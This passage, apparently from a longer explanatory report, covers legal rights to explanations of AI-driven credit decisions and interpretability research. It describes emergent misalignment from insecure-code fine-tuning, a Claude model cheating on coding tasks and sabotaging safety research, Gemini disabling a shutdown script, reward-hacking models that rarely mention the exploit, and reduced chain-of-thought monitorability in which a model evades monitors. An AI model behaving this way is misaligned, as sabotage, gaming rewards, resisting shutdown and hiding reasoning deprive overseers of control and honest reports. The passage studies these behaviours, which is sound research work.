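The EU has since added a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a company or public body bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

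Unlike the GDPR's rule, this one also applies when the decision is not fully automated. It would cover a loan refusal by a bank employee who had read an AI system's recommendation. Whoever used the system to make the decision has the duty to explain it. In a case like CK's, that would be the phone operator, not the company that supplied the score.

The right in Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but people may not be able to use it before 2 December 2027. EU lawmakers postponed much of the AI Act shortly before the right was due to start. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk rules for uses including credit assessment now start on the later date. The amending regulation does not change Article 86 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date stayed the same. But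 lawmakers also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Until those apply, a lender can argue that its system is not high-risk and that it therefore doesn't have to explain it.

Another provision strengthens the lender's argument. The AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this provision would allow a bank to keep an old scoring system unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Courts have not yet settled how these provisions fit together.

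For now, someone in CK's position is better off relying on the GDPR, although lawmakers are revising that as well. A separate bill covering data protection was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the original proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights (reported in Turki, *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org, 2026).

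### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant why in an adverse action notice. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* notes that lenders must also give reasons when they cancel existing credit or change its terms. The notice must give the main reasons but need not include a counterfactual. The applicant in the example might learn that their debt was too high for their income, but not that a debt of 2,000 euros would have been acceptable.

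In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them explicitly to machine learning. As the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, the bureau told lenders that they could not excuse a missing explanation by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the bureau said that lenders could not pick reasons from its own sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

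The bureau withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others on unrelated subjects. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau said it was cutting back its enforcement and now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It did not argue that lenders may give vague or inaccurate reasons, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents.

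The legal duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act. Lenders that use AI now have less official guidance on what counts as an adequate reason, and less cause to expect the bureau to check. State attorneys general and other federal agencies share some of the bureau's powers, so they could still enforce the duty.

The bureau changed Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one removes the "effects test", which allowed people to challenge a lending rule that treated everyone alike on paper but put one group at a disadvantage. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule guts the bureau's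 enforcement of fair lending. An adverse action notice cannot replace the effects test, because it gives the reasons for a decision about one applicant and doesn't show how the same model treats everyone else.

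## Models trained on insecure code that turned hostile in general

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then began to include claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to hire a hitman. Nobody had fed the model such statements, whereas users had fed them to Tay. A lender can explain a refused loan by stating what income or debt would have changed the decision, but that kind of explanation is little help when a model's responses change on many subjects at once.

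The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers don't want, and here training a model in one bad behavior had produced many others.

### Insecure code and the control runs

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which the researchers first reported in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

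The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each and used another copy of GPT-4o to score them for harm and discard incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. However, the researchers had selected these eight questions. The rate was 6% on a larger set that they had fixed in advance, according to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) with Owain Evans, who supervised the project.

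The same data made about half of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned but had almost no effect on weaker models. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggested that weaker models may not detect what is wrong with giving flawed code to someone who seems to be a beginner.

To find out which part of the data mattered, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several variations:

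| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | 20% misaligned |
| Secure code for the same requests | Almost none misaligned |
| The same insecure code, requested for purposes such as teaching | Almost none misaligned |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Few misaligned |

The last row makes it unlikely that training on insecure code simply removed GPT-4o's safeguards. The model trained to comply helped with harmful requests but was rarely hostile, while the one trained on insecure code still refused most such requests.

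The teaching version is the most informative because its answers contained exactly the same code but did not make the model hostile. The code alone therefore cannot explain the hostility. Betley and colleagues think the important difference is the intent that the data implies, since giving flawed code to a teacher is helpful but slipping it to a beginner is not.

The researchers found this by accident while testing whether models could describe their own habits, when a model trained on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. Before publishing, they asked other AI researchers to predict the result. Evans told AXRP that people "really did not predict this kind of thing", and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by researchers who built on the work, also describes the result as highly unexpected to the experts surveyed. Evans calls the survey "little", so it is weak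 evidence about the field as a whole, but he knew of no earlier theory that had predicted the effect.

The insecure-code training data was artificial, but Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had found the same effect with training much closer to its usual methods. A Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in unrelated ways. When Anthropic had the model help with safety research on a real codebase, the model tried to sabotage the work.

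### Hostility that depends on the prompt

A later test weakened the result of the teaching control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with questions worded like the training data, for example by mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time, and almost never to ordinary questions. For GPT-4o, the rate with the reworded questions was only 0.3%.

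In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) did not find the expected contrast in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. The evidence that intent matters is therefore good for GPT-4o but weaker for other models.

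Diluting the bad data can also hide the problem from tests that use only ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model answered the usual questions almost perfectly, but when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of them were misaligned.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that training with such a prompt reduces misalignment in ordinary use, apparently because the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour. But the misaligned answers returned under some harmless system prompts, and were especially common under one nearly identical to two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

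Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned when given the same prompt. This is evidence that a model's earlier training can determine whether such instructions are harmless, though it does not show how xAI trained Grok.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The control runs showed which data caused the change, but not what had changed inside the model. To find out, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another model's activations as a combination of a few internal features (directions that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts). The procedure has five steps:

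1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn each set of activations into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the activations from that list.
3. Run the language model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and find the features whose average strength rose most.
4. Strengthen or weaken each of these features while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes.
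5. Label the features that affect behaviour by reading the passages that trigger them most strongly.

In a common version, the second step uses

f = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c

where h is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training sets W, b, D and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has a length of 1. The autoencoder learns by minimising

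‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 4 for a certain word, and the autoencoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly with strengths of 3, 4 and 0, or of 0, 0 and 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature.

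The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate strengths. If it uses only the third feature, at strength s, it minimises (5 − s)² + λs. The minimum is at s = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the strength is 4.5 instead of 5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposes a design that reduces the penalty's side effects. Other autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of features. For example, one that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses for a Llama model keeps 64 of about 131,000.

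### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They also made new training sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. The model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

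The researchers compared nine misaligned models with the original on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then tested each by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α is how strongly to add it. A negative α weakens the feature. If α is too far from zero, the model writes nonsense, so the researchers limited α to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

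Ten features had the most influence on misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to role-play jailbreaks. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models made misaligned answers less common.

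Steering in both directions is much better evidence than the comparison alone, because the feature could have risen as a by-product of some other change. The feature could also serve as a warning, since it rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models had not yet given any misaligned answers in the tests.

The toxic persona explains only part of the bad behaviour. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase errors. Several of the other ten features also concerned sarcasm. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models, so several features probably acted together.

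Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens characters like these because the model then matches the training answers more closely. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the change spreads to other subjects.

Some written reasoning supports this account. When the researchers rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, the models' chains of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A chain of thought may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer, but here it agrees with the evidence from the activations.

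### How easily further training reversed it

Wang and colleagues also found that a little good data almost eliminated the misalignment. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time on secure code. After 35 steps, using either 120 or 200 examples (the paper gives both figures), only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though it had nothing to do with code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour decreased but did not return to its original level.

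That repair may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, almost none of its ordinary answers were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for Python formatting, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, which is still low, but the original GPT-4o's rate was zero.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a different doubt, about how quickly a model can be realigned. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. Anyone testing such a repair should therefore check whether the good and bad examples differ in ways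 unrelated to their content, although the study covered only one model and does not show that OpenAI's data had the same flaw.

### Why the change spreads

One possible explanation is that a single direction in the activations controls many kinds of bad behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained on different narrow datasets end up with nearly the same direction. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a direction found by comparing aligned and misaligned models could be a blend of the toxic persona, the sarcastic characters and other features that become more active together.

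Nadaf looked for such directions before any fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, so any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and found four main directions for each. The sets overlapped far more than random directions would, with a score of 0.513 compared with about 0.0008.

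To test whether these shared directions mattered, Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction d with a length of 1, the calculation is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

If h is (5, 0) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then h · d is 3, and subtracting 3d from h gives h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in the direction of d. Removing the shared directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, and adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

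This is strong evidence that the model already had the directions it needed to become hostile. The prevention result is harder to interpret. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have stayed aligned partly because the training no longer worked.

This does not explain why a model does not learn to be malicious only when it writes code. Evans told 80,000 Hours that an assistant who is helpful and honest about everything except Python would be a very strange character who hardly ever appears in the original training text. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a generally malicious assistant and 1 in 100,000 to one who is malicious only about code (both numbers are invented). Both would write the insecure code equally often, so the training data does not favour either, and the generally malicious assistant remains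 100 times more likely. In the version of the data where a teacher asks for the code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the data does not favour either malicious character over a helpful one.

Another explanation, from a 2026 paper cited in *Knowingly Wrong*, is that models learn the broad behaviour because training can reach it more easily than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this paper compared the two by efficiency and stability. Training changes parameters in small steps, so it should tend to find a solution that requires only a small change. This may be Evans's explanation in different terms, if a familiar type of character takes less change to bring out than an unfamiliar one.

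Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run stayed meaningfully better aligned on other subjects while fitting the bad advice equally well. The experiment covered one model, one dataset and one way of varying the training, so a narrow solution could still exist.

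How far misalignment spreads may also depend on what the model already does well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on an artificial set of tasks and found that misalignment spread further from tasks the models had learned reliably. The paper suggests that a model uses the same internal computations for a familiar task across subjects, so a change in one subject affects the others.

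Fine-tuning may make a model hostile partly by making it forget its safety training, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues got the same effect in a Qwen model that had never had any post-training, and OpenAI got it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

Choosing between these accounts is hard because researchers have tested them on different models and data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 training datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate often behaved badly in quite different ways. A theory that predicts only the overall rate, or that treats misalignment as varying only in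 degree, would miss these differences.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

An autoencoder can miss a concept even when the model uses it. In the numerical example above, suppose the first feature stands for villains, the second for advice and the third for villains giving advice. When a villain gives advice, the autoencoder minimizes its loss by using only the third feature. Someone watching the first would see a strength of zero and conclude that no villain was present. The autoencoder can also leave out a concept that is rare in the training text, and whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from the analysis.

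The labels are uncertain too. People usually choose them from the passages that trigger a feature most strongly, but the feature may mean something different in passages that trigger it weakly. One of OpenAI's ten features is labelled "first person narrative", and it isn't obvious from that label why strengthening the feature should make a model misaligned. Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour even if its label is wrong.

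Tests of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks have been discouraging. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. They did worse than simple probes, which also needed little compute. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders on tasks such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted the autoencoders to win, but the improvements kept disappearing when they found a strong method for comparison.

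Wang and colleagues at OpenAI were more favourable, reporting that the autoencoder helped them find hypotheses to test quickly and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A probe needs examples of the concept it should detect, so it suits a known target such as harmful intent. With an autoencoder, researchers can find concepts they hadn't thought to look for, such as sarcasm in a model trained on bad car advice.

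Wang and colleagues also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without any questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person could read through 100 features, but would have to recognise the dangerous ones.

This was also an easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew that the models were misaligned, could measure the misalignment with an existing set of questions, and were comparing models separated by only a brief round of training. Nadaf later found related directions without an autoencoder, by contrasting reckless and careful speakers, but only after the OpenAI study had drawn attention to personas. For now, sparse autoencoders seem more useful for suggesting causes than for detecting known ones. They also don't show how features affect one another as a model produces an answer.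 Researchers try to trace those effects with attribution graphs.

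## A language model's account of its own arithmetic and reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the answer through the model's internal features and found that it had used a different method.

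### Two routes to 95

One set of features estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to one for "the sum is near 92". Another set worked out only the sum's last digit, getting 5 from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The model's account was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no sign that it carried a 1 or added the tens separately. They also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation, and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

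Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's method and its explanation to how it learned each skill. Training adjusted the model's parameters until it added correctly, by whatever method worked, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written. Nothing made the explanation match the method, so the model's account was plausible but not faithful.

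The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contained no sums. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the addition rather than just responding to text that looks like a sum.

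### How attribution graphs work

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one piece of a model's output, with links for their effects on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a replacement for parts of the model, built from features that people can interpret.
2. Run the model on one prompt, and correct the replacement so that it gives exactly the same output.
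3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. Delete the features and links that made little difference.
5. Label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
6. Change the features in the original model, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Most layers of a language model have an attention part, which moves information from one word to another, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. The method replaces only the neurons. The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles the sparse autoencoder that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona. But an autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, while a transcoder learns to predict what a block of neurons will produce from what it receives. Its features can therefore stand in for the neurons' calculation:

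aₗ = J(Wₗxₗ) and ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, with k ≤ l

Here xₗ is the list of activations that layer l receives, aₗ is the list of feature strengths, and J sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The estimated output of the neurons in layer l is ŷₗ, which is a sum over layers because a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. Training determines W and D. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

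On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the best replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. To study a prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original model's attention and add whatever the replacement failed to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The output then matches the original's exactly, although the replacement may still compute it differently.

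The link from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Suppose "ends in 6" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and "ends in 9" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). Their links to the "6 + 9" feature are 1.0 and 1.2, which add up to 2.2. If the threshold is 1.5, the feature becomes active when both digits are present but not when only one is.

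Ameisen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why the model needs such a feature. A feature that reads the digits directly can't be active for every pair that adds up to 5 without also being active for some pairs that don't. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the inputs for the first two sums are both above the feature's threshold, the input for at least one of the other two must be as well, although neither sum equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that handles particular combinations of digits.

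Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which to delete, the researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale them so that each feature's inputs add up to 1. They then calculate total influence as

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A contains the direct links, A² the paths with two steps, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. If "ends in 6" supplies 60% of the input to "6 + 9", which supplies half the input to "95", that path has a strength of 0.3. A direct link of 0.1 would raise the total to 0.4. Deleting the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

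Finally, the researchers returned to the original model and reversed the strength of the feature for "ends in 6". The model confidently answered 98. Its estimate of the size was intact, but the last digit was the one for 9 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, as in 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the idea that the model has separate routes for the size and the last digit, but the graph does not fully explain how it computes the last digit.

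A broader test compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. The replacement also predicted the effects of interventions fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew with each further layer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

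The method's largest gap is attention, which it copies from the model without explaining. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose B. The graph traced this choice to features that mark the right option, but did not show how the model knew 1945 was right.

Error nodes can also hide the cause of a model's response. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in mixed capital and lowercase letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes at the mixed-case words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

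The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can determine the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact, this suppression can lead it to invent an answer. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about a fictitious person named Michael Batkin. They could have missed it if they had looked only at the graph for an invented answer, because the suppressed features would not appear there.

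For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding nothing dangerous with this method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition after it had given the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could be a more faithful account of how the model reached that answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which prompted much of the later research. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Cues like this, or a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy on 13 kinds of task by up to 36 percentage points.

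These models lacked the training that newer reasoning models get, which rewards them for reaching correct answers through long chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

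The six kinds of hint included a user's report that a professor favoured a certain answer, an answer hidden in data attached to the question, and a message containing an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a system.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose a question has four options, and a model switches from its original answer to the hinted one 40% of the time and to the other two a combined 10% of the time. Chance would account for about 5 of the 40 percentage points, or an eighth, so the researchers would divide the share of cases that mentioned the hint by seven eighths.

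On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models did not omit it to be brief. Further training on difficult tasks raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

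The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

Comparing answers with and without a hint can show that the written reasoning left out a cause, but not what the model did instead. For that, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs on three small calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku:

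| Task | Written reasoning | Source of the result according to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Uses the square root of 64 | The square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | Mentions a calculator, which the model did not have | No visible calculation, probably a guess |
| The same cosine, then multiplied by 5, after the user suggests that the result is 4 | Gives the cosine as 0.8 | 4 ÷ 5 |

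In the last case, the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer to a cosine that would lead to it. The true cosine is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to match. In the square-root task, the model still calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 even when they changed the suggestion. The examples were artificial, and the researchers had a good idea beforehand of what they would find.

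### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning can still show readers at least some of how a language model reached its answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform one after another before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the calculation.

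Chen and colleagues' hints let a model copy the answer instead of working it out. Their results are therefore strong evidence that a chain of thought can omit an influence on an easy choice, but weaker evidence that a model could hide a long and complicated plan. This holds even though models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because copying a hinted answer takes no more work on a hard question than on an easy one.

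A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even when the task is hard. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate a cosine even by writing out its steps, so it made something up. Written reasoning is most informative on tasks that a model can do only with its help.

A model's chain of thought can help explain its behaviour. In a Google DeepMind study, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chain of thought made it fairly obvious that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, although its behaviour had looked like an attempt at self-preservation.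 When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

The researchers used the written reasoning to form a hypothesis, then tested it by changing the prompt. This is safer than trusting the reasoning alone, and it takes much less work than tracing features in a large model.

In December 2025, OpenAI used 13 evaluations to study how well written reasoning helps monitors catch misbehaviour. According to Winsome Marketing's summary, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did much better than ones that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, warns that chains of thought are not reliable proxies for what happens inside a model, and calls for checks on the mechanisms themselves. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. A monitor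 is useful if it often catches misbehaviour, but a doctor who wants to know why a model suggested a diagnosis needs the explanation of that suggestion to be right.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

A monitor that reads chains of thought depends on models continuing to write down what matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra this way. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company found Astra significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

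OpenAI measures how much evidence of misbehaviour a model's chain of thought contains. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's description of the two conditions it used: an ordinary one, in which researchers did nothing to change what the monitors could see, and an adversarial one, in which they encouraged the model to evade the monitors.

OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but said these findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. It also said Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in seemingly unrelated text, and thought evasion might be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

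That limit makes sense if a model can leave out only what it does not need to write, but models need to write less as they improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, as noted earlier, solves far more problems than previous Claude models without writing out the steps. If a model can do a task entirely in its activations, its chain of thought may contain nothing incriminating even when the model is not trying to hide anything. A fall in OpenAI's measure therefore does not establish that a model has become more deceptive, though either way a monitor has less to read.

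*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that within a year, this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer work as people now expect it to. OpenAI says it is still working to preserve this monitoring. Six days after publishing the system card, the company added that the lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Asking a model about its activations

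If models write down less of their reasoning, it becomes more important to know whether they can report what happens in their activations. The addition example suggests they cannot, but it is only one example. To test this properly, researchers need to know something about the activations that the model could not have learned from the text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Jack Lindsey steered a model towards a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. When the concept was capital letters, the model described something like loudness or shouting.

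In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. This timing matters because a model that had already written several words about shouting could infer from its own text that something was influencing it.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the most effective strength and layer. The model almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing, so a tendency to say yes cannot explain the result.

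In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it. The model usually called the word an accident when asked about it. When he also added the direction for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word, so a person who can alter those activations can make it claim an intention it never had.

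These results are compatible with the model's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59, because noticing a single concept that someone has made unusually strong is much easier than describing how several features interacted in a calculation. Other self-reports can also be informative. For example, the model trained on insecure code correctly rated its own alignment as low. But even the best model missed the injected concept four times out of five, so a model's report that nothing unusual is happening is very weak evidence.

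### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Attribution graphs came out of an effort to work out all the mechanisms of a neural network, as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

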